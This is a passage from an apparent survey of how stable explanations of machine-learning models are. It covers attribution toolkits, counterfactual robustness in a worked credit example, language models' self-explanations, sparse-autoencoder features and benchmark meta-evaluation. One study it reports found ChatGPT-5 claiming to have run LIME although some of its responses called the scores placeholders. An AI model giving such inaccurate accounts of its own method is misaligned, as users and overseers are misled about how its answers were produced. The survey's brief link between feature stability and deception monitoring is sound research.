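The other four methods Peter and colleagues compared (the plain gradient, occlusion, feature ablation and deconvolution) gave identical explanations across packages once the settings matched. They left out methods whose settings or supporting software differed, where ordinary users would be most likely to get different results. The comparison covered only five methods, one network and one medical condition, too few to establish how common such failures are. But it does show that naming the method and its settings may not be enough to reproduce an explanation, so a published result should also name the package and its version.

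None of the toolkits that Le and colleagues or Peter and colleagues surveyed has a metric for implementation consistency. Quantus could readily add one because it already wraps explanation methods from both Captum and Zennit. It could run the same method through both libraries on a few inputs and warn the user if the results differed.

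## Counterfactuals, language-model explanations and learned features

Two attributions are easy to compare because both score the same features. Other explanations take the form of advice, text or patterns inside a network, so researchers must first decide when two of them count as the same. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore sort metrics by type of explanation as well as by the quality they measure. The general-purpose toolkits mainly score attributions, so most tests for other types come from specialised software and individual studies.

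### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision, such as "the bank would have approved your loan if you had earned €46,000". For an input x and a model M, a typical method looks for the x′ with the lowest cost(x, x′), usually a distance, such that M(x′) ≠ M(x). A counterfactual is valid if the model actually gives x′ a different decision.

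*Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of robustness. The first three concern whether the advice still works if the bank retrains its model before the applicant returns, if it has several equally accurate models to choose from, or if she follows the advice imprecisely. The fourth resembles input stability for attributions, in that similar applicants should receive similar advice.

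#### A credit example

Suppose a bank approves an application when

income − 0.5 × debt ≥ 40

with both amounts in thousands of euros. An applicant earns €41,200 and owes €12,000. Her score is 41.2 − 6 = 35.2, so the bank refuses her. If she can change only her income, the cheapest valid advice is to earn €46,000, which gives a score of exactly 40. More cautious advice would be to earn €48,000, which gives 42.

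The bank then retrains its model, and the weight on debt rises from 0.5 to 0.55. An income of €46,000 now gives 46 − 6.6 = 39.4, so the bank refuses her again although she followed its letter. An income of €48,000 gives 41.4, which is still enough for approval.

Validity after retraining is the share of counterfactuals that still work under an updated model. If three rounds of retraining give debt weights of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60, the €46,000 advice works under one of the three updated models and the €48,000 advice works under all three.

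A stricter measure, Δ-robustness, requires the advice to work for every model whose parameters lie within a distance δ of the original ones. If each parameter can change by up to δ, the worst case for an income of y is a lower weight on income, a higher weight on debt and a higher threshold. The advice passes if

(1 − δ) × y − (0.5 + δ) × 12 ≥ 40 + δ

For y = 48, this holds up to δ = 2/61, or about 0.033. For y = 46, it fails for every δ above zero, because the advice lies exactly on the boundary. With δ = 0.005, an income of about €46,300 would be enough.

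When people follow advice slightly imprecisely, the invalidation rate is the expected share of their attempts that fail. The table assumes that the applicant's eventual income misses the target by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of €1,000.

| Measure | Advice to earn €46,000 | Advice to earn €48,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the applicant | €4,800 more income | €6,800 more income |
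| Validity over three retrained models | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| Largest δ that it survives | 0 | 0.033 |
| Invalidation rate | 50% | 2.3% |
| Shortfall that makes it fail | Any | More than €2,000 |

*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) calls a counterfactual δ-robust if a model drawn at random from a permitted set has probability at least δ of classifying it as the original model did. If the new debt weight is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.60, that probability is 1/3 for the €46,000 advice and 1 for the €48,000 advice. Despite the similar name, this property differs from Δ-robustness, where Δ is the size of the permitted change rather than a probability.

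In this example, the robust counterfactual requires the applicant to earn €2,000 more than the ordinary one does. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues report that many studies find this trade-off between robustness and the size of the change required. They add that the trade-off is less well understood for neural networks, where several robust methods often find counterfactuals that require smaller changes than those found by ordinary methods.

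#### Advice that works and advice that stays the same

*Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) raises the question of whether counterfactuals should stay the same after a small change or vary to reflect it. It measures robustness by comparing the sets of counterfactuals generated before and after a change to the input or the model.

Measuring the distance between explanations can give a very different result from checking their validity. When the debt weight rises to 0.55, the advice requiring the least change moves from €46,000 to €46,600. That is a small distance, but an applicant who has reached €46,000 is refused again. Validity matters more to someone already following the advice, while similarity matters more when two applicants compare their letters.

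Similar applicants sometimes need different advice. For example, the bank approves anyone whose income score or savings score reaches 1. The nearest approved point is (1, 0.80) for an applicant at (0.81, 0.80), and (0.80, 1) for one at (0.80, 0.81). These counterfactuals are 20 times as far apart as the applicants. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues describe Leofante and Potyka's remedy of giving each applicant a set of different options. If both applicants receive an income option and a savings option, the matching options differ by only 0.01.

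#### CARLA and RobustX

*CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) presents a library for comparing counterfactual methods and uses it to test 11 of them on six measures: cost, violations of constraints such as a fixed age, unnecessary changes, success rate (validity under the original model), running time and yNN. To find unnecessary changes, the library undoes one recommended change at a time and checks whether the remaining changes still work. None of the six measures shows whether a recommendation still works after the model is retrained or when a person slightly misses the recommended values.

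The yNN score is indirectly related to robustness. It is the share of a counterfactual's five nearest neighbours in the data that the model puts in the same class as the counterfactual. For a neural network on the Adult Income data, it was 0.60 for a method that selects real people as counterfactuals and 0.23 for Wachter's method, which uses gradients to find a nearby input. Counterfactuals that resemble real data are more likely to remain valid under other models, according to work that Jiang, Leofante and colleagues review. But yNN doesn't measure how much of a bank's advice will still hold after it next retrains its model.

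*RobustX* (Jiang, Marzari and colleagues, 2025) presents a library for robust counterfactual explanations. It has nine methods designed for robustness, four ordinary methods for comparison and five robustness metrics. The metrics measure robustness to retraining, bounded parameter changes (with a separate probabilistic estimate), differences between equally accurate models, and altered inputs. None of them covers people following a counterfactual's advice imprecisely, although two of the library's developers had listed this problem in their survey a year earlier.

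In a demonstration, Jiang, Marzari and colleagues trained a small network on the Ionosphere dataset and generated counterfactuals for 102 inputs. They set δ to 0.005. Every counterfactual was valid under the original model.

| Method | How it chooses a counterfactual | Distance from the input | Δ-robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCE | Closest valid point | 2.95 | 0% | 3.4 s |
| KDTreeNNCE | Closest training example in the other class | 5.76 | 51.6% | 0.2 s |
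| MCER | Generated point, with a robustness requirement | 4.84 | 64.8% | 137.6 s |
| RNCE | Training example, with a robustness requirement | 6.03 | 100% | 3.9 s |
| PROPLACE | Balances realism and distance, with a robustness requirement | 6.02 | 100% | 12.9 s |
| STCE | Designed for changes that occur naturally in retraining | 7.30 | 100% | 39.7 s |

MCE's score of 0% is expected from the credit example, because the closest valid point lies on or next to the boundary, where some permitted model will reject it. Ordinary retraining might still leave many of these counterfactuals valid. RNCE's counterfactuals are twice as far away as MCE's but only 5% farther than KDTreeNNCE's, which suggests that robustness adds little distance for a user who already wants realistic examples. The comparison favours methods such as RNCE and MCER, which are designed for the property the metric measures.

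#### Newer tests

*RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 methods and includes a separate test of "future validity". It generates counterfactuals for a model trained on the German Credit dataset, then checks whether they still work on a model trained on a related dataset, South German Credit. The paper describes the score as a share of the counterfactuals that originally worked, but its formula divides by all inputs. The published numbers fit the formula with 50 inputs, so the last column below gives the recalculated share of originally working counterfactuals that still work on the second model. The results are for neural networks.

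| Method | Works on the current model | Works on both models | Share of working advice that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| RBR | 1.00 | 0.76 | 76% |
| CVAS | 0.92 | 0.70 | 76% |
| ROAR | 0.90 | 0.68 | 76% |
| TReX | 1.00 | 0.70 | 70% |
| PROBE | 0.60 | 0.34 | 57% |
| APAS | 0.92 | 0.42 | 46% |

PROBE is designed to give advice that still works when people follow it imprecisely, so its low score here does not mean it does that badly. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues cite evidence that robustness to imprecision and robustness to model changes are unrelated in general, even for linear models. LARR's perfect score may not carry over to other data, since it found no valid counterfactual for a neural network on the COMPAS dataset. Robust advice can also be impractical. On COMPAS, ROAR changed all seven features, while Wachter's method changed one.

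Advice can also fail because the bank has the wrong facts. Suppose the applicant leaves her debt blank and the bank estimates it at €12,000, but she owes €14,000. An income of €46,000 then gives a score of 39 and fails, while €48,000 gives 41 and succeeds. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner, 2026) tested ten methods on four datasets by deleting values, filling the gaps with estimates and applying the resulting advice to the true inputs. With one missing value, the median share of advice that worked was 0.856 for robust methods and 0.713 for the others. With three, it was 0.703 and 0.589. The robust methods did better even though they were not designed for missing values, but much of their advice still failed.

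### Language models' explanations of their own answers

A language model can answer a question and explain its answer in the same response. This avoids the many extra model calls that LIME and SHAP need, but the explanation is not guaranteed to describe how the model reached its answer.

Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two records, such as product listings from different shops, refer to the same thing. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) studied language models' explanations of their own decisions on this task, using ten datasets. They asked Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B for a decision, a score for each feature and a counterfactual version of the records. They used three prompts: a direct request, a request to reason step by step, and a request with ten solved examples with explanations.

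They compared the feature rankings from different prompts with Kendall's tau. This is the number of feature pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If two prompts give the rankings (title, price, brand, colour) and (title, brand, price, colour), five of the six pairs agree and tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

For Claude and Llama, average tau was often between 0 and 0.5. If there are no ties, this means that two prompts put 50% to 75% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6, or 80% of pairs. Teofili and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to 0. Average scores varied by less than 5% between runs, so randomness probably explains little of the disagreement.

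#### What a change of prompt changes

A low score does not prove that the explanations are wrong. The prompt is part of the model's input, so a request for step-by-step reasoning may change how the model makes its decision. The model may also imitate the explanations in the solved examples. A cleaner test would keep the question and the model's answer fixed and vary only the wording of the request for an explanation. The model should give the same reasons whenever the requests mean the same thing.

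Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated their scores, and collected 20 responses from each. Claude described an informal rule of thumb and said it had not run LIME. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, but some of its responses described the scores as "illustrative placeholders". Llama named different procedures for different records, including word similarity and differences in value. If a model has no fixed procedure for producing scores, there is little reason to expect the scores to be stable.

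Other results give stronger reasons to doubt the explanations. Teofili and colleagues removed the highest-ranked features step by step and measured the area under the curve of the model's F1 score. A smaller area means the highest-ranked features mattered more to the model. The area was below 0.1 for methods that test altered inputs, compared with 0.15 to 0.32 for self-explanations that ranked whole fields such as title or price. The models' counterfactuals for whole fields changed the decision in 63% to 81% of cases, compared with 82% to 100% for the other methods.

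Self-explanations were also inconsistent when the models scored individual words instead of whole fields, with correlations often close to zero. This is weaker evidence against self-explanations, because CERTA, a method that tests altered inputs, also had low average correlations on this comparison, from 0.15 for ChatGPT-5 to 0.35 for Claude.

#### Comparing written counterfactuals

Teofili and colleagues compared counterfactuals by the cosine similarity of their words, giving rare words more weight. Similarity was high in some cases but varied widely. Two counterfactuals can score high even when they make entirely different changes, because each repeats most of the original record. Suppose a record has ten different words, and two counterfactuals each replace a different one. They share eight words, so their similarity is 0.8 if all words have equal weight. Comparing only the edits would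 avoid this problem.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues test whether model-written counterfactuals change the answer and whether they alter the input no more than necessary. Both tests assess one explanation at a time, so passing them would not show that a reworded request produces the same advice.

### Features and circuits inside networks

Some explanations describe the model's internal workings instead of one decision. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites such a list, h, as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

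z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z contains one activation per pattern, or feature. The function σ keeps the activations non-negative and most of them at zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction ĥ. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible, and researchers then interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it.

#### Changing the random seed

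Comparing two SAEs trained on the same language model with different random seeds is a test of repeat stability, because the model being explained stays the same. The comparison requires matching features between the SAEs. Features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one SAE may correspond to feature 9,000 in the other.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair the features of two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to maximize their average cosine similarity. They count a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both give it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of them. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each still appeared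 in none of the others. Many unshared features had clear interpretations, so a convincing description of a feature is not evidence that another training run would find it.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time on average. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but not necessarily because SAEs have improved. Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model, compared only decoder directions, and used half as many features as Paulo and Belrose did for Pythia. Paulo and Belrose had found that larger dictionaries overlap less.

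The average combines many features that reappeared in nearly every SAE with a smaller group that reappeared in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features of each kind, taking out four times as many unstable ones to allow for their lower activity. Removing the stable features still did much more harm to the reconstruction of h and the prediction of the next word. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

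#### Different features in the same space

Two SAEs can capture the same information without sharing any features. Suppose one SAE's features point along the three axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another's point along (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). The highest cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.67, so none of the features match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

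Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability in real SAEs is of this kind. The unstable features in each SAE concentrate in a smaller part of the space, which is similar across seeds. Their effective dimension is about 59% to 65% of the total, compared with about 80% for stable features. Some overlap between seeds would occur by chance, since a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions captures about 60% of the variance of unrelated directions. But Gerasimov and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise one SAE's unstable features by their directions, and it worked almost as well on an SAE trained with another seed, which is better evidence of similarity.

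Whether this counts as robust depends on how the SAEs are used. Removing a whole subspace from a model may give similar results with either SAE, but monitoring one feature as a sign of deception requires that feature to appear in both.

#### SAEBench and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*SAEBench* (2025) tests SAEs with metrics such as how well a few features predict a concept, how well automatic descriptions fit the features and whether removing features makes a model forget a subject. No metric in its list of contributions is named for stability across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from features that reappeared across many seeds, and it remained competitive with a standard SAE on SAEBench. SAEs with very different levels of seed stability can therefore score well on the benchmark.

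*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has two tracks. One evaluates methods that find circuits, the network components and connections most important for a task. The other evaluates methods that locate a variable the model uses, such as a quantity it must store. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the benchmark scores the first track by measuring faithfulness at several circuit sizes and taking the area under the curve. It scores the second by changing the located value and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Neither score compares results across seeds or data samples.

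In the shared task, methods that combined several results or filtered out components with unstable contributions did particularly well at finding circuits. This suggests that stability can help researchers find a faithful circuit, although the benchmark scores only faithfulness.

For a direct test, a tester could extract one circuit from 500 example prompts and another from 500 new prompts for the same task, then compare them. If each circuit has 100 connections and they share 60, the overlap is 60 of 140 distinct connections, or 0.43. A low overlap would not by itself show that either circuit is wrong, because networks can contain several components that do the same job. The tester should also check whether each circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on the other set of prompts.

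### Which measures carry over from attributions

Repeated runs, small input changes and worst-case searches can also test other explanations, once there is a way to compare two of them. The Lipschitz ratio works directly on single counterfactuals because they are lists of feature values. Written reasons are harder to compare. "Your debts are too high" and "you owe too much" mean the same thing to an applicant but share few words, so a measure based on word overlap would show instability where there is none.

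| Explanation | Measures that carry over | What needs a new definition |
|---|---|---|
| Single counterfactual | Distance and Lipschitz ratio for similar inputs | Whether old advice still works after retraining or an imprecise attempt |
| Set of counterfactuals | Average and maximum change over altered inputs | Distance between two sets of options |
| Feature scores written by a language model | Rank correlation and top-k intersection | Which prompts ask for the same explanation |
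| Written reasons | Comparison of repeated runs | When two texts give the same reason |
| SAE features | Cosine similarity between two directions | Which features to pair, and whether to compare single features or the space they span |
| Circuits | Share of components in common, within one network | When circuits with different components do the same job |

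## Whether the robustness scores can be trusted

A robustness score depends on its formula, the software's default settings and often random draws. Researchers call the testing of such metrics meta-evaluation. A metric is reliable if it gives similar results under similar conditions, and valid if it measures the property it is named for. A metric that returned 0.3 for every explanation would be perfectly reliable but not valid.

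### Six metrics that behave like three

If several metrics measure one property, they should rank explanation methods in roughly the same order. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a large scale with a benchmark called LATEC. It combines 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics, of which 11 measure faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity. The data are flat images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, which describe an object as a set of points in space. There are three datasets of each kind and three networks for each dataset. Some methods work only on certain networks or data, which leaves 7,560 combinations. Klein and colleagues scored each one on 50 inputs.

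The table gives some of the robustness ranks for images. Rank 1 is the most stable of the 17 methods. Expected Gradients, also called GradientSHAP, is a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines instead of using one. Raw attention is a heatmap of the weights that a transformer network gives to different parts of the image.

| Method | Local Lipschitz | Max-Sensitivity | Continuity | RIS | ROS | RRS | Average |
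|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Gradient | 7 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Raw attention | 10 | 9 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 8.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 3 | 2 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 9.3 |
| LIME | 16 | 16 | 4 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 14.5 |
| KernelSHAP | 17 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 14.5 |

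A researcher who ran only Max-Sensitivity would choose Integrated Gradients, but one who ran only the three relative metrics (RIS, ROS and RRS) would choose Expected Gradients and rank Integrated Gradients behind at least ten other methods.

Across all 17 methods, the rank correlation is 0.94 between Local Lipschitz and Max-Sensitivity, and more than 0.99 between any two of the relative metrics. But the correlation between Local Lipschitz and RIS is −0.04, so a method's rank on one is almost no help in predicting its rank on the other. The same correlation is −0.21 for the medical scans and 0.42 for the point clouds. On images, Continuity has a weak negative correlation with each of the other five metrics. It tests a different kind of change, sliding the image across the frame instead of adding noise.

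#### Absolute and percentage changes

Much of this pattern follows from the formulas. For a given image and altered copy, RIS, ROS and RRS divide the same percentage change in the explanation by different quantities, none of which depends on the explanation method. The choice of denominator affects how much each copy and image counts, which can reorder methods with similar scores, but it adds no information about how far the explanation moved. Local Lipschitz and Max-Sensitivity start from the absolute change instead.

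Absolute and percentage changes can favour opposite methods. This could happen when one heatmap concentrates on a single pixel, another spreads its scores widely, and a small edit to the image changes a second pixel's score in each.

| Heatmap | Scores before | Scores after | Absolute change | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | (1, 0.001) | (1, 0.003) | 0.002 | 200% |
| Spread out | (1, 0.80) | (1, 0.90) | 0.10 | 12.5% |

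The concentrated heatmap is 50 times as stable as the spread-out one when measured by absolute change, but the spread-out heatmap is 16 times as stable when measured by percentage change. Both calculations are correct, but a viewer would not notice the change that makes the concentrated heatmap look unstable.

LATEC's complexity ranks support this explanation. The five methods with the most concentrated heatmaps on images are LRP, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, InputXGradient and guided backpropagation. They take five of the top six places on Local Lipschitz but places 11 to 15 on RIS. Expected Gradients has the least concentrated heatmaps of all 17 methods. Integrated Gradients gives a score near zero to any pixel close to its single baseline value. Expected Gradients compares the same pixel with many baselines, so it can give that pixel a larger score.

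Integrated Gradients also did well on OpenXAI's versions of the relative metrics, which don't let tiny scores dominate. This provides further support, although the data were tabular. Randomness may also lower the rank of Expected Gradients on the absolute metrics, since each of its explanations in LATEC used 40 random draws, while Integrated Gradients used none.

LIME and KernelSHAP came last on every metric except Continuity, and Klein and colleagues advise against using them on complex, high-dimensional data. But they used only ten random samples per explanation to score about 200 patches of an image. With so few samples, two runs on the same image could differ greatly. The low ranks are a reason for caution about these settings, but they don't show how stable the methods would be with more samples.

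#### Reporting the disagreement

Klein and colleagues object to the common practice of averaging a few normalised scores, because one outlying metric can dominate the average. Their alternative has four steps:

1. Standardise the scores, and take the median over the 50 inputs for each metric, dataset and network.
2. Average these medians over the datasets and networks for one kind of data.
3. Rank the explanation methods separately on each metric.
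4. Report the mean and median rank of each method, together with the standard deviation of its ranks.

The standard deviation is the most useful addition. For Integrated Gradients on images, the standard deviation of its ranks across the robustness metrics is 5.2. Whole numbers drawn at random from 1 to 17 have a standard deviation of 4.9, so the metrics' ranks for this method agree no better than chance. No metric ranked it between 2nd and 10th, so its average rank of 8.3 is misleading in suggesting a middling method.

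Klein and colleagues also tested whether the metrics' ranks varied significantly less than random ones. Averaged over faithfulness, robustness and complexity, they did in most cases for Expected Gradients and KernelSHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for DeepLIFT and InputXGradient. The metrics disagreed to a similar degree across datasets and networks, so a researcher can't avoid the problem by testing on different images.

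The average rank still depends on which metrics go into it. Three of the six robustness metrics, the relative ones, are near-duplicates that measure percentage change, so percentage change gets half the weight. If the absolute metrics, the relative metrics and Continuity each got a third of the weight, Expected Gradients would stay first with an average rank of 5.0, but Grad-CAM would overtake the plain gradient, with 5.7 against 6.5. Adding more metrics doesn't remove this bias if the new ones resemble those already included.

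Agreement between metrics doesn't prove they are valid either. LATEC's three complexity metrics agree almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues distrust them because all three treat each pixel separately. As a result, the metrics rate a compact heatmap of one region as more complex than scattered dots, even though the compact heatmap looks simpler to a person.

The metrics' settings are another reason to doubt the scores. Klein and colleagues used only five altered copies per image for Local Lipschitz and ten for Max-Sensitivity, so the true maxima may be much higher. When a metric's scores hardly distinguished the methods, they adjusted its settings before ranking. The noise for Local Lipschitz has a standard deviation of 0.1 on photographs but 0.0002 on scans of the retina. Such adjustments make the ranking clearer, but a setting that separates the methods may not matter to a user. Storing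 the heatmaps with 32 bits per number instead of 64 also turned some of them into all zeros and produced infinite or undefined scores.

SmoothGrad did not substantially improve robustness in LATEC, whereas Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing usually lowered Max-Sensitivity. SmoothGrad's random draws may again partly explain this difference, as may tiny scores that smoothing doesn't stabilise.

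### The same metric in different toolkits

LATEC compares different metrics within one set of software. Le and colleagues instead compared versions of a single metric, Infidelity, on one handwritten digit. They ran the original code and three toolkits, all with default settings. Lower Infidelity scores are better. InterpretDL is a library of explanation methods for the PaddlePaddle machine-learning framework, and Saliency is a gradient method.

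| Software | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP | Saliency | Saliency divided by Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 | 8.3 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 | 216 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 | 1.3 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 | 5.9 |

The three methods rank in the same order in every row, but the gaps between their scores vary. Saliency's score is 216 times as bad as that of Integrated Gradients in Quantus, but only 1.3 times as bad in Captum.

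Le and colleagues attribute the differences to the packages' default changes to the image. The size of these changes has a large effect because infidelity averages squared errors. In the earlier example of the model 2x₁ + x₂, the wrong attribution (1, 2) had an infidelity of 0.25 with changes of 0.5. With changes of 5, the same model and attribution give an infidelity of 25.

The packages must also differ in something other than the size of their alterations, such as which pixels they alter together. The score for Integrated Gradients is about 20,000 times higher in Quantus than in the original code, which would fit alterations 143 times as large if the model responded linearly. But the score for Saliency is about 535,000 times higher, which would require alterations 731 times as large.

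Four random rankings of three methods would all match only once in 216 attempts, so the shared order is probably not a coincidence. But the results come from a single image, so the order may not hold in general. In Quantus, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP differ by only 3%, and a different digit could reverse their order. The four versions also share one definition of infidelity, so their agreement is evidence that they implement it similarly, but not that the definition is good.

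The result also doesn't carry over to robustness metrics, where changing the settings can reverse the ranking. In the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂), the gradient scores better than Shapley values on Max-Sensitivity when the noise is too small to flip the gradient, and far worse when the noise is larger.

### MetaQuantus

Checking a metric's validity directly would require knowing the correct score for an explanation, which usually means knowing the correct explanation. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) call this the challenge of unverifiability. They test reliability instead, using a software library, MetaQuantus.

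#### How the test works

MetaQuantus first scores a set of explanations with the metric under test. It then alters the inputs or the model, generates new explanations and scores them again. A minor alteration leaves the predicted class unchanged, while a disruptive one changes it. For images, Hedström and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each pixel, between −0.001 and 0.001 for a minor alteration and between 0 and 1 for a disruptive one. To alter a model, they multiply every weight by a random number centred on 1, with a small spread for a minor alteration and a large spread for a disruptive one.

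A good metric should react very little to a minor change but clearly to a disruptive one. MetaQuantus measures this with four numbers between 0 and 1.

| | After a minor change | After a disruptive change |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | p-value for a difference between old and new scores | 1 minus that p-value |
| Ranking | Share of explanation methods that keep their rank | Share of cases in which the score gets worse |

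The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing systematic had changed, so a high value means that the two sets of scores look alike. The ranking result after a minor change is the share of explanation methods that keep their rank. For example, if a metric gives three methods scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 before the change and 0.2, 0.95 and 0.9 after it, the first method keeps its rank and the other two swap, so the result is 1/3.

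A test's overall score is the average of the four numbers. For Local Lipschitz on ImageNet photographs, one of the two tests gave 0.498, 0.485, 0.895 and 0.498, for an overall score of 0.594. The final score is the average of the results for altered inputs and altered models.

#### Results for robustness metrics

Hedström and colleagues tested two metrics from each of five categories. The robustness metrics were Max-Sensitivity and Local Lipschitz, and each used ten altered copies per input. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and customised MNIST contains handwritten digits pasted onto photographs.

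| Dataset | Overall, Max-Sensitivity | Overall, Local Lipschitz | Ranks kept, Max-Sensitivity | Ranks kept, Local Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.610 | 0.615 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| MNIST | 0.649 | 0.741 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.639 | 0.710 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Customised MNIST | 0.637 | 0.697 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

Robustness and randomisation metrics had the highest overall scores of the five categories. Tiny changes seldom altered how the robustness metrics ranked explanation methods, whereas only 18% to 33% of ranks stayed the same under the two faithfulness metrics on the three smaller datasets. The ImageNet figures look best partly because that experiment compared three explanation methods instead of six, so a third of ranks would stay the same by chance, rather than a sixth.

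Local Lipschitz did clearly better than Max-Sensitivity on the three smaller datasets, largely because of one of the two disruptive tests. In that test, Max-Sensitivity got worse in only 0.4% to 8% of cases, compared with 50% to 79% for Local Lipschitz. This may be because the metrics divide the change in the explanation by different quantities. This version of Max-Sensitivity divides it by the length of the input, while Local Lipschitz divides it by the size of the small edit. If noise doubled the length of an image and the explanation moved as far as before, Max-Sensitivity would halve, and the explanation would appear more stable. This flaw doesn't affect a comparison of two explanation methods on the same image, because both scores are divided by the same length.

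#### How to read the scores

The scores range from 0 to 1, but neither end is a realistic reference point. To check their framework, Hedström and colleagues built a fake metric that returns the same numbers whatever the model, data or explanation. It passes both parts of the test for minor changes and fails both parts of the test for disruptive ones, so its overall score is 0.5. The ImageNet scores of 0.610 and 0.615 are only slightly higher than this.

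A metric that draws random samples also cannot get a perfect score. If a minor change has no systematic effect, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. The two robustness metrics scored between 0.36 and 0.58 on this part of the test, so most of their results are about as good as possible. With 0.5 on this part and 1 on the other three, the highest overall score would be 0.875.

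The disruptive test rests on a weaker assumption, that a robustness score should get worse when the input or model is ruined. This assumption fails for the linear model 2x₁ + x₂, whose gradient is (2, 1) everywhere, so the correct Max-Sensitivity is 0. Replacing the weights with random numbers produces another linear model, whose gradient is also constant, so the correct score is still 0. MetaQuantus would count this correct score as a failure. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that real metrics may not meet the assumption, and they don't expect results close to 1 on this test. A low result is a reason to inspect a metric's formula, as with Max-Sensitivity's denominator, but not enough to reject the metric.

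#### Whether metrics in one category agree

Hedström and colleagues also found that metrics in the same category had more similar MetaQuantus results than metrics in different categories. Earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues and by Gevaert and colleagues had found low correlations between metrics, especially faithfulness metrics. The studies compare different things, and two metrics can react similarly to noise but still rank explanation methods differently. LATEC tests those rankings directly, and its results are evidence against treating robustness metrics as interchangeable.

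MetaQuantus can't settle the disagreement in LATEC because its experiments included only the two metrics based on absolute change, not Continuity or the relative metrics. Even if all six had passed, Integrated Gradients would still rank first on some and eleventh or twelfth on others. Hedström and colleagues also caution that reliability doesn't imply validity.

### Newer meta-evaluations

*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, March 2026) found a similar pattern for explanations of which features make a model's prediction uncertain. The model makes several predictions for the same input with random parts of the network switched off, and an explanation method produces an attribution for each. A feature's contribution to the uncertainty is the variance of its scores across these attributions. If income scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in three runs while age scores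 0.3 every time, income accounts for all the uncertainty and age for none. An ordinary stability metric would count this disagreement between attributions as a fault, although it is the information that the explanation conveys.

The calculation works only if the explanation method adds no randomness of its own, so it excludes LIME and sampled versions of SHAP. Schiller and colleagues examined whether the resulting explanations are stable by including RIS and a repeatability score among eight metrics, and they ran sanity checks on the metrics. They used a wine dataset and MNIST digits. Most of the metrics ranked the methods consistently from one sample to another, but overall agreement was low, and Schiller and colleagues conclude that no single metric is sufficient. Consistent rankings across samples are evidence of reliability, but they don't determine which metric to believe when the rankings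 conflict.

#### Brain scans and clinical evidence

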